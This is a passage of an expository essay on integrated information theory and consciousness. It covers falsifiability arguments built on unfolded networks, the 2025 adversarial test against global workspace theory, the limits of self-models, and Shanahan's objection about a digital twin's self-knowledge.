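| 0 (or 8, when the barrier lifts) | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | 110 | 100 |
| 2 | 010 | 010 |
| 3 | 101 | 110 |
| 4 | 111 | 001 |
| 5 | 011 | 101 |
| 6 | 001 | 011 |
| 7 | 100 | 111 |

The code on the right is binary counting with the digits reversed. The first bit flips with every quarter, the second flips if the first is on, and the third flips if the first two are on. Influence between the bits runs only from left to right, so Φ is zero. In the other code, which Hanson and Walker chose at random, each bit's next value depends on both of the others, and they found a Φ above zero in every state.

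Hanson and Walker then distinguish two levels of description for the booths. At the abstract level, both booths are the same cycle of eight states, one of which lifts the barrier. At the lower level, each state is a particular pattern of bits, and the booths differ. If researchers infer experience from behavior or anything else at the abstract level, they have to reach the same verdict on both booths, and IIT is wrong about at least one. If they infer it from the bits, they are using the same facts that IIT uses to calculate Φ, so the inference can never disagree with the prediction. Hanson and Walker conclude that IIT is already false at the abstract level and unfalsifiable at the lower one.

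IIT's proponents can fairly object that the booths differ in their wiring as well as their codes, and that an engineer could discover this by intervening on the bits. But nobody disputes that the causes and effects differ, and she still wouldn't know whether the booths differed in experience.

The numbers would also change under later versions of the theory. Under version 4.0, each bit of the right-hand circuit is a complex of its own, and under the 2026 revision neither of these noiseless circuits has any φ at the level of its bits.

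### When reports and predictions can vary separately

In *Falsification and consciousness*, Kleiner and Hoel (2021) prove a more general result, which they attribute to the usual way of testing theories of consciousness rather than to IIT in particular. In their account, an experiment produces two kinds of data. The experimenter applies the theory to internal data, such as a brain scan, to predict a set of possible experiences, then infers one experience from report data, such as a button press. The theory fails if the inferred experience isn't in the predicted set.

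Suppose the two kinds of data are independent, meaning that the internal data can change while the report stays the same, and suppose the theory doesn't make the same prediction about every system. Then for any report, there are two possible systems that would both give it but for which the theory predicts incompatible experiences. The experimenter infers the same experience in both cases, so at least one prediction fails. Kleiner and Hoel conclude that either every inference from reports is wrong or the theory is already false. The proof doesn't depend on feedback, so it applies to most current theories.

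A theory can avoid this result if its predictions depend strictly on what the system reports or could report. Behaviorism does this, and Kleiner and Hoel think global workspace theory arguably does too. But they prove that any such theory is either already false or unfalsifiable, because no conceivable data could separate its predictions from the reports. They hope some theory or test can loosen the dependence, though they don't know of one.

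The first result is less damaging than it sounds, because it counts an inference as "wrong" if it fails for even one possible system that would give the same report. The rule that anyone who reports seeing red does see red could hold for every human and fail only for unfolded networks. IIT's supporters can therefore keep using people's reports if they can justify trusting them more than machines' reports.

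Kleiner and Hoel think this restriction to humans would be too severe, since researchers also study consciousness in octopuses and other animals. They add that independence may occur within a single human brain. This is possible under IIT because the theory distinguishes a unit that happens to be off from one that is fixed off. If an experimenter could briefly disable some neurons that were going to stay silent anyway, IIT would imply that the person's experience might change, even though no neuron fired differently and her report stayed the same.

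### Which reports to trust

Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, give a reason for trusting people more than machines. They accept a report as good evidence if three conditions hold: they have no grounds to suspect a lie, the mechanisms that connect experience to speech or movement are working, and the speaker is similar to us in relevant ways, such as brain structure. An unfolded robot fails the last condition. Studies of people provide evidence that feedback is necessary for human consciousness, while the cerebellum, whose processing is largely feedforward, seems to have no particular role in it. Usher and colleagues therefore think it reasonable to doubt the robot, even though no test of its behavior could prove it wrong. (A functionalist will say that the robot is similar to us in the way that matters.)

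They also reject the premise that using brain measurements must be circular. Researchers could test whether experience requires feedback by disrupting feedback in one area of a volunteer's brain with magnetic pulses and asking whether her experience changed, or by trying the pulses on themselves. They could interpret the result without assuming the theory.

The pulses would disrupt what the brain does as well as how its parts interact. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to replace the feedback with a feedforward circuit that performed the same function, but the volunteer would then report no change whether or not her experience had disappeared. Usher and colleagues reply to this objection that the pulses still test what human consciousness requires, even if they can't show what consciousness requires in general.

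They also reply that the unfolding argument would rule out functionalism too. Different algorithms can sort a list into the same order, and a giant lookup table could in principle hold a conversation without any reasoning. Functionalists usually identify an experience with the right kind of internal processing, so they also distinguish between systems that behave alike. Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun (2020) make a related complaint in the subtitle of *A reply to "the unfolding argument"*, where they call for a move "beyond functionalism/behaviorism".

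Doerig and colleagues consider functionalist theories safe from their unfolding argument. They sketch a feedforward version of a global workspace, in which each layer copies the workspace's contents to the next and other processes can read them at any point. Herzog and colleagues go further and say that if theorists define a workspace by its function, even a lookup table has one. Usher and colleagues answer that this is behaviorism, not functionalism. They seem right, because if only outputs count, it can't matter how the brain computes them. The unfolding argument therefore relies less on functionalism than on a restriction to behavioral evidence, which most functionalists have good reason to reject.

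Herzog and colleagues also argue that anyone who accepts IIT has to give up its axioms. If experience can vary while every report stays the same, they say, we can't trust reports about experience, and in their view the axioms rest on such reports. A supporter of IIT can answer that each of us checks the axioms against our own experience, not against what other people say. This is only a partial answer, because an unfolded copy of the supporter's brain would go through an equivalent check and find the axioms just as obvious, even though, according to IIT, it would have no experience.

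### A test in human brains

Experiments on people can still count for or against parts of IIT. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of IIT against a version of global workspace theory that gives a central role to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. In this adversarial collaboration, supporters of both theories helped to design the experiment and agreed in advance which results would count against their own theory, while neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

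The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for a few targets. Researchers recorded their brain activity with functional MRI (120 people), magnetoencephalography (102) or electrodes inside the skull (34). Every image was clearly visible, so they could look for activity that matched what people were seeing and for how long.

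| | IIT | Global neuronal workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers decode what someone sees? | **Predicted:** best from the back of the cortex. **Found:** yes, and adding prefrontal data didn't help | **Predicted:** from prefrontal cortex as well. **Found:** yes for the kind of image, but mostly not for which way a face was turned |
| How long does the activity last? | **Predicted:** as long as the image, at the back of the cortex. **Found:** yes at 25 of 657 electrodes, but information about a face's orientation faded after half a second | **Predicted:** prefrontal bursts when the image appears and when it disappears. **Found:** in the main analysis, none of 655 electrodes showed both bursts |
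| Which areas synchronize? | **Predicted:** early visual areas and areas that respond to faces or objects, throughout the image. **Found:** only brief synchrony | **Predicted:** prefrontal cortex and areas that respond to faces or objects, briefly. **Found:** not with the planned measure, but yes with another one |

Ferrante and colleagues regard the lack of lasting synchrony as a serious challenge to IIT, and the missing second burst as a serious challenge to the rival global neuronal workspace theory. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the consortium declined to give a verdict, and supporters of the workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) has since set out plans to test both theories in mice and non-human primates.

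The experiment didn't measure φ. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical or computational core of either theory is difficult to test directly, so they tested claims about where and how the brain implements it. Theorists could revise those claims and keep the core. The decoding result wasn't critical for IIT, because decoding measures extrinsic information. Synchrony is also a correlation that an observer measures, but IIT's proponents had agreed beforehand that its absence would count against the theory.

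### The charge of pseudoscience

In 2023, after the consortium had announced its first results, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. PsyPost's *consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes "a particularly low point" in the debate that year. *Conscious Causality, Observer–Observed Simultaneity, and the Problem of Time* reports that the critics found it implausible that a grid of logic gates could be conscious even while inactive, and adds that no prediction specific to IIT has been borne out. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues replied in 2025 in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, presenting the dispute as a clash between two paradigms.

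Kleiner and Hoel would set aside the complaint about the grid, since a surprising prediction can't count against a theory unless there is something to compare it with. They also note that scientific theories often make predictions that nobody can check. Physicists, for example, believe what their theories imply about the inside of a black hole because those theories have succeeded where people can check them, but IIT doesn't yet have a comparable record.

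The review *Illuminating consciousness* classifies IIT as "empirically grounded; some claims contested as unfalsifiable", which seems fairer than "pseudoscience". IIT's prediction about lasting synchrony was tested and failed, but no one has proposed a way to test its claim that an inactive grid has an experience.

### From human brains to perfect models

Researchers also can't directly test the claim about perfect models. The adversarial collaboration studied ordinary brains, in which function and causal structure don't vary separately, so even complete success for IIT wouldn't have shown which of the two matters for experience. To separate them, an experimenter would have to change a system's causal structure while preserving its function, which guarantees that no subject's report changes.

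Trying the experiment on yourself wouldn't help either. You would sincerely remember an experience whether or not you had had it, as the restored Tononi does in Shanahan's thought experiment.

The evidence for IIT's claim about models therefore has to be indirect. Researchers would test the theory on people and then extend it to machines. Usher and colleagues describe two approaches to extending it. Researchers can follow a "humility principle" and say nothing for now about the consciousness of systems very different from us, or they can extend what they learn about humans by analogy or by arguing that the theory is the best explanation available.

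The humility principle would protect IIT from the unfolding argument, because what the theory implies about a feedforward robot would no longer count against it. But IIT's proponents would have to stop saying that a computer lacks the experience of the brain it simulates. To keep that claim, they need both the more ambitious attitude and a theory that explains human experience much better than its rivals do. The results published in 2025 don't show that IIT does.

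Functionalists can't test their own claim directly either. Functionalism and IIT both predict that a perfect model of your brain would say it is conscious, so hearing it say so wouldn't favour either view.

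## Whether a system's model of itself can ground its experience

Every model so far has been separate from the system it models, like the register that logs the swapping pair or a computer that simulates a brain. But a brain also models itself. It tracks where your arms are, what you are attending to and roughly what you know. The information about the system and the information of the system are then in the same brain, so a good enough self-model might seem to supply the experience that a separate model lacks.

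Under IIT, carrying complete information about itself isn't enough to give a system experience. In Shannon's sense, everything carries such information, because the mutual information between a variable and itself is its entropy. The sensor chip in Tononi's camera carries a million bits about its own present state if all its states are equally likely, yet its φ is zero. A self-model in the usual sense is more selective, in that it is a part of a system, such as a group of neurons, whose states stand for the states of the whole system or of its other parts.

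### Can a self-model be perfect?

Suppose a system has n on/off units, and k of them form its self-model. The self-model has 2^k possible states, while the whole system has 2^n. If k is smaller than n, each state of the self-model is compatible with 2^(n−k) states of the whole, and nobody can tell these apart by reading the self-model. A system of ten units with a three-unit self-model has 1,024 possible states, and its self-model has 8, so each state of the self-model is compatible with 128 states of the whole. If a brain consisted of 100 billion on/off neurons and a tenth of them formed a self-model, each state of the self-model would be compatible with 2^(90 billion) states of the brain.

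Counting is inconclusive for continuous quantities, because a single number with infinitely many digits can encode two others by alternating their digits. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved more generally that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains her, whether the system is classical or quantum, deterministic or random. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains that the observer can't tell apart two states of the whole system that leave her in the same state, and that at least one such pair exists if the system includes anything besides her.

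These results allow very good self-models, for three reasons. The first is that a system may never enter most of its possible states. The swapping pair and its register together have sixteen possible states, while the register alone has only four. But once the register is logging the pair, only four of the sixteen states occur, each with different contents in the register. Anyone who reads the register then knows the state of all four units, until an experimenter sets them to one of the other twelve states.

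A self-model can also be coarse. You can know that your hand is raised without knowing the state of any particular neuron.

Finally, a self-model can describe a system's rules instead of its present state, and rules can be short. "Each unit copies the one before it" describes a ring of a million units as well as a ring of ten. Programmers have written programs that print their own complete text. A system could in principle use its own rules to work out how it would respond in any situation, though not which state it is in now.

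Knowing the rules a system follows doesn't always reveal what it will do. *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (Fields, Glazebrook and Levin, 2024) cites a theorem by the mathematician Henry Rice, which implies that no general procedure can work out from a program's text what the program will output for every input.

A prediction can also affect its own outcome. If a machine predicts whether its pointer will swing left or right, and then uses the prediction to push the pointer the other way, its prediction will always be false. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) proves a result of this kind and attributes it to the logic of the arrangement rather than noise or a lack of computing power. The paper allows that a predictor could be highly accurate on the great majority of ordinary tasks, but rules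 out a guarantee that it will be right every time.

Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, mentions a further limit. A version of Cantor's theorem suggests that a system with more than one property can't express all its own properties. For instance, the swapping pair has four states, but there are sixteen ways to divide them into those that have some property and those that lack it. The pair therefore has too few states to name each property with a different state.

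### Can a system check its own self-model?

A system may be unable to verify its model of itself, even if the model is accurate. Fields and colleagues treat a representation as a description that a system stores as data. They argue that no part of a system can determine everything that it, or any other part, is able to observe. Adding a part to monitor the others doesn't help, because it has the same limitation. They conclude that self-models are at best heuristic and that a system can't, in general, test its own.

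Aerts reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*. He considers an observer who answers yes-or-no questions about himself and can switch to a state in which he gives the opposite answers. If the observer tries to find out in that state whether his own observations are reliable, he runs into a version of the liar paradox. If he correctly answers "no", then his observation was reliable and the answer should have been "yes".

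Aerts stresses that real observers can still be right about many things with high probability, but they can't confirm by themselves that an observation was perfect. A second observer could confirm it for them, but would face the same problem.

No brain could have a complete and verified model of itself, so if experience required one, nobody would be conscious. Any theory that bases experience on self-models therefore has to allow partial or inaccurate ones.

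### Experience without a self

According to IIT, experience doesn't need a self-model, which is why Tononi and Boly leave a sense of self out of their axioms.

The mathematics fits this, because the formula for φ does not require any unit to represent another. Under version 4.0 of the theory, the swapping pair forms a complex even though no part of it represents the pair. On this view, a large grid of logic gates could have a rich experience even if nothing in it corresponded to "I".

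People who meditate or take certain drugs sometimes report experiences without a sense of self. These reports give IIT limited support. To report the experience afterwards, a person has to remember it as something that happened to her, so she has a self-model by then. She may also have kept a very simple one throughout without noticing, perhaps a sense of where she was or what she was attending to. The reports make it plausible that experience can occur without thoughts about oneself or a feeling of being someone, but they can't show that every kind of self-model had stopped working in her brain.

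### The same self-model inside and outside a complex

A self-model could add something to experience even if experience doesn't need one. Under IIT, it does so only if its units belong to the complex. This has little to do with the model's accuracy, as a small example shows.

We can add a third unit, M, to the units A and B and have it copy B at every step. M is then a tiny self-model, because anyone who reads it knows B's state one step earlier. The two devices in the table differ by a single wire.

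| | First device | Second device |
|---|---|---|
| A copies | B | M |
| B copies | A | A |
| M copies | B | B |
| What M shows | B's state one step earlier | B's state one step earlier |
| Complex under version 4.0 | A and B | A, B and M |

In the first device, M has no effect on A or B, so it is outside their complex, like the register that logs the swapping pair. In the second device, B affects M, M affects A, and A affects B. Wherever someone cuts this circle, she breaks at least one working connection. No smaller set of units has any φ, because any two of them are connected in only one direction. All three therefore form a single complex, in which M specifies a distinction of its own, with B as its cause and A as its effect. (Under the 2026 revision, both devices would need some noise to have any φ, but M would still be outside the complex in the first device.)

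M is equally accurate in both devices, but according to IIT, it contributes to an experience only in the second, through B's effect on M and M's effect on A.

It also makes no difference whether M's state is true of B. If we rewire the second device so that M comes on when B was off, and A comes on when M was off, anyone who reads M in the ordinary way will be wrong about B every time. But the rewiring in effect only swaps the names of M's two states, so the cause-effect structure is otherwise unchanged.

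Accuracy isn't always separate from φ, though. If M often copied B wrongly, it would be a worse record of B, and B would have less influence on M, so the second device would have a lower φ under version 4.0. When a self-model's accuracy depends on connections inside the complex, damage to those connections affects both accuracy and φ.

Two facts about people fit this account. Many neuroscientists think the cerebellum predicts the results of the body's movements, which would make it a kind of detailed self-model, yet people without a cerebellum seem to have much the same experiences as everyone else. People who have lost an arm often feel that it is still there, sometimes in a definite position or in pain. Their experience is vivid even though their self-model is badly wrong about the body. IIT would attribute the phantom arm to a structure within the brain's complex, whether or not that structure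 matches a real arm. Neither fact is strong evidence for IIT, since most other theories can accommodate both.

An accurate model can still affect a system's experience indirectly, by being useful to the system. Olesen, Waade and colleagues (2023), in *Phi fluctuates with surprisal*, measured surprisal in simulated agents that evolved to perform tasks. An agent's surprisal is high when its sensors register something improbable. As the agents evolved, surprisal fell while fitness and integration rose. Within single trials, surprisal fluctuated together with IIT 3.0's measures of consciousness. So integration may tend to develop in systems that cope well with their surroundings, even though the calculation of Φ treats those surroundings only as background conditions.

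### Theories that make self-models central

Other theories give self-models a much larger role. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues that there are no selves, only systems with models of themselves. On his account, a self-model is "transparent" when the system can't recognise it as a model. When you sit in a chair, for example, you experience yourself sitting there rather than a representation of someone sitting there.

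Metzinger's account mainly explains why experience seems to belong to someone. He has studied meditators' reports of awareness without a sense of self, so he doesn't treat a full self-model as necessary for all experience. IIT could accept much of what he says about selves, provided the units of a transparent self-model belong to the complex.

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory is harder to combine with IIT. To control an arm, the brain uses a simplified model of the body that includes the arm's position but not its number of muscles. Graziano proposes that the brain also builds a simplified model of its own attention. When you look at an apple, this model represents you as having some kind of mental hold on the apple, and leaves out the neurons and signals involved. So if somebody asks, you say that you have an experience of the apple and that the experience doesn't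 seem physical.

Some evidence suggests that a model of one's own attention would be useful. People can pay attention to something they aren't aware of seeing, but their attention is then less stable, as one might expect if they lacked a model for controlling it.

In Graziano's theory, the self-model matters partly because it is incomplete. A complete and accurate model of attention would describe neurons competing with one another, and a person who consulted it might not be inclined to talk about an intangible experience. The theory explains how a brain, or a machine, comes to *claim* that it has experiences. Someone who starts from the certainty of her own experience, as IIT does, will answer that the theory doesn't explain the experience itself. Graziano's supporters can reply that her certainty is one of the claims the model produces.

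Higher-order theories of consciousness hold that a mental state is conscious when you represent yourself as being in it. In the philosopher David Rosenthal's version, seeing red is conscious if you have a suitable thought that you are seeing red. The thought itself needn't be conscious, so you don't have to notice it.

A higher-order thought can be false. You might have the thought that you are seeing red while your visual system registers green, or while you have no matching visual state at all. Rosenthal holds that it would then be for you as if you were seeing red. On his view, what an experience is like therefore depends on the content of the higher-order thought, even if that thought is wrong. Critics find this hard to accept because it seems to allow a conscious state that doesn't exist.

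Graziano and Rosenthal therefore care about a self-model's content and how the rest of the brain uses it. Its accuracy isn't what makes it matter for them either. One part of a brain could use another part's information about the whole brain without any outside observer, just as it can use information from a hidden picture of a face.

Under IIT, this use counts only as a causal role within a complex. In the second device, A uses M by copying it, so proponents of both approaches can agree that M matters there. They disagree about a brain simulation on an ordinary computer. A higher-order theorist can say that the simulated self-model has the right content and use, while IIT's proponents answer that its units don't belong to a suitable complex.

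### Two geometries of information

Friston, Wiese and Hobson (2020), in *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness*, make their own distinction between probability distributions *of* things and *about* things. They start from the free energy principle, which describes how organisms and other systems keep themselves in their typical states. Such a system has a "Markov blanket", a set of states through which all influence between its inside and outside passes. A bacterium's blanket would include its surface.

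The states inside and outside the blanket are statistically related through it. Each average internal state therefore corresponds to a probability distribution over the states outside. Friston and colleagues call this distribution a belief, in a purely mathematical sense in which a bacterium has beliefs about the fluid around it.

They then use information geometry, which measures how far apart probability distributions are, in two ways. The *intrinsic* geometry measures how the distribution of internal states changes as time passes. The *extrinsic* geometry measures distances between the beliefs that those internal states encode. For bell-shaped beliefs with the same standard deviation σ and averages μ₁ and μ₂, the extrinsic distance is

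distance = |μ₁ − μ₂| / σ

Suppose a change inside a bacterium corresponds to a change in its estimate of the outside temperature from 20 to 22 degrees. If the estimate has a standard deviation of 1 degree, the distance is 2. If the standard deviation is 4 degrees, the distance is 0.5.

"Intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have different senses in Friston's framework and in IIT, as Olesen and colleagues point out, so Friston's distinction doesn't map neatly onto information "of" and "about" a system. Friston's intrinsic geometry is based on the probabilities that internal states actually have as the system develops, whereas IIT's intrinsic information is based on what would happen if someone set the system to each of its possible states. A set of isolated, noisy memory cells could have an intrinsic geometry in Friston's sense without forming a single complex in IIT's.

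The two frameworks also associate the mind with opposite sides of the distinction. Friston and colleagues say that one might naturally connect a system's material side with the intrinsic geometry and its mental side with beliefs about the world. *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, a review, similarly connects the two descriptions with the third-person view of science and the first-person view of experience. IIT instead associates experience with the system's own structure.

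But Friston and colleagues don't claim that the extrinsic geometry makes anything conscious. It gives a system only computational properties, and being able to assign beliefs to a system doesn't show that it really has any. They note that we could equally well say a lectern believes that the best way to persist is to do nothing.

They suggest that conscious systems differ from others in that their models reach further into the future and compare several possible courses of action. To be puzzled by its own experience, a system would also need beliefs about its beliefs, which requires Markov blankets nested within other Markov blankets. Self-modelling is therefore important, but only in making the system puzzled by its experience. They regard the boundary between conscious and unconscious systems as vague, like the boundary between a few grains of sand and a heap, whereas IIT's exclusion postulate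 draws a sharp one.

Friston and colleagues ask what integrated information is about if nothing connects it to external states. IIT's proponents would say that it doesn't need to be about anything, because an experience gets its meaning from its own structure. That answer is consistent, but it leaves them less able to explain why a person's beliefs about her own mind are ever correct.

### Shanahan's question about self-knowledge

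In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan turns this into an objection. He uses the name "Twin Tononi" for the digital copy that results from gradually replacing Tononi's neurons. The twin behaves exactly as Tononi would, so he keeps defending IIT and insisting that he is conscious. Then somebody shows him a scan revealing that a computer simulation produces everything he says.

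The twin can refuse to believe the scan, admit that he isn't conscious, or give up the view that simulations aren't conscious. Refusing to believe the scan would be unreasonable, since it is accurate. He won't admit that he isn't conscious, because Tononi and Koch describe consciousness as the one fact a person is absolutely certain of, and whatever leads Tononi to say so has an equivalent in the twin. Shanahan concludes that the twin will abandon his opposition to functionalism. Tononi would have to reply that the twin is wrong about himself.

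Shanahan then asks what makes Tononi's own claim any better. He argues that a person's claim to know that she is conscious should depend on whatever makes her conscious, which under IIT is her brain's high Φ. But nobody says "I am conscious" because she has studied a scan of her brain and calculated Φ, so Φ seems to play no part in what she says.

He contrasts the brain with a machine that could make the claim legitimately. The machine would have a high Φ and would calculate the Φ of any system, including itself, from a description. If engineers replaced its parts with digital equivalents that lowered its Φ, it would calculate a low value and report that it wasn't conscious.

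Such a machine would be very hard to build. Olesen and colleagues say that calculating Φ is usually far from feasible for networks much larger than about ten units. The counting limit would also apply, because Φ depends on the present state of every unit in a complex, and a part of the complex can't store all of those states. The machine could perhaps avoid this limit by keeping a description of an earlier state in a memory outside the complex. But these difficulties don't answer Shanahan, whose point is that we make our claims without any such calculation.

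IIT's proponents could first reply that knowledge of one's own experience doesn't rest on evidence of this kind. Tononi and Boly say that an experience exists "immediately and irrefutably", while we can only infer that other people have experiences. If you are in pain, the pain itself justifies your claim to be in pain, whereas the twin makes the same claim with no pain to justify it. Similarly, two people can describe an oasis in the same words when one sees it and the other is hallucinating.

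This is a reasonable account of how you and the twin could differ, but no one can use it to tell which of two speakers is the twin, because both will offer it. The same difficulty affects every attempt to test IIT on functionally equivalent systems.

A second reply is that Shanahan is looking for the wrong cause. Φ is a number that summarises a structure, and we shouldn't expect the number to cause speech. The structure itself consists of causes and effects among neurons, including some that lead to speech. Tononi and Boly go further and say that a conscious person, rather than her neurons, causes what she says. So under IIT, an experience is involved in a person's claim to have it.

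But a system's structure can help produce a claim without making the claim reliable. The twin's very different structure produces the same words, so the words don't depend on having the right structure. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is no guide to the temperature, even when the room happens to be at 20 degrees and the warmth of the air has some effect on the glass.

IIT's best reply is probably that people's claims do depend on the structure of their experience, within the range of changes that occur in ordinary brains. For example, a person may say that two spots look close together. According to IIT, connections between neighbouring neurons in her visual cortex help make that experience spatial. If some of those connections are damaged, IIT predicts that her experience will change, and the damage may well change what she says about the spots too. Her reports could then be a good guide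 to her experience even though the same reports from a digital copy would not be a good guide to the copy's, just as a working thermometer is a good guide to temperature even though someone could build a fake that showed the same readings.

This reply makes IIT's account of self-knowledge depend on facts about how human brains are wired, which researchers can investigate. But it supports much less than absolute certainty. Its explanation of why a person's reports are reliable also assumes that IIT is right about what her experience is, and Twin Tononi would find that explanation equally convincing.
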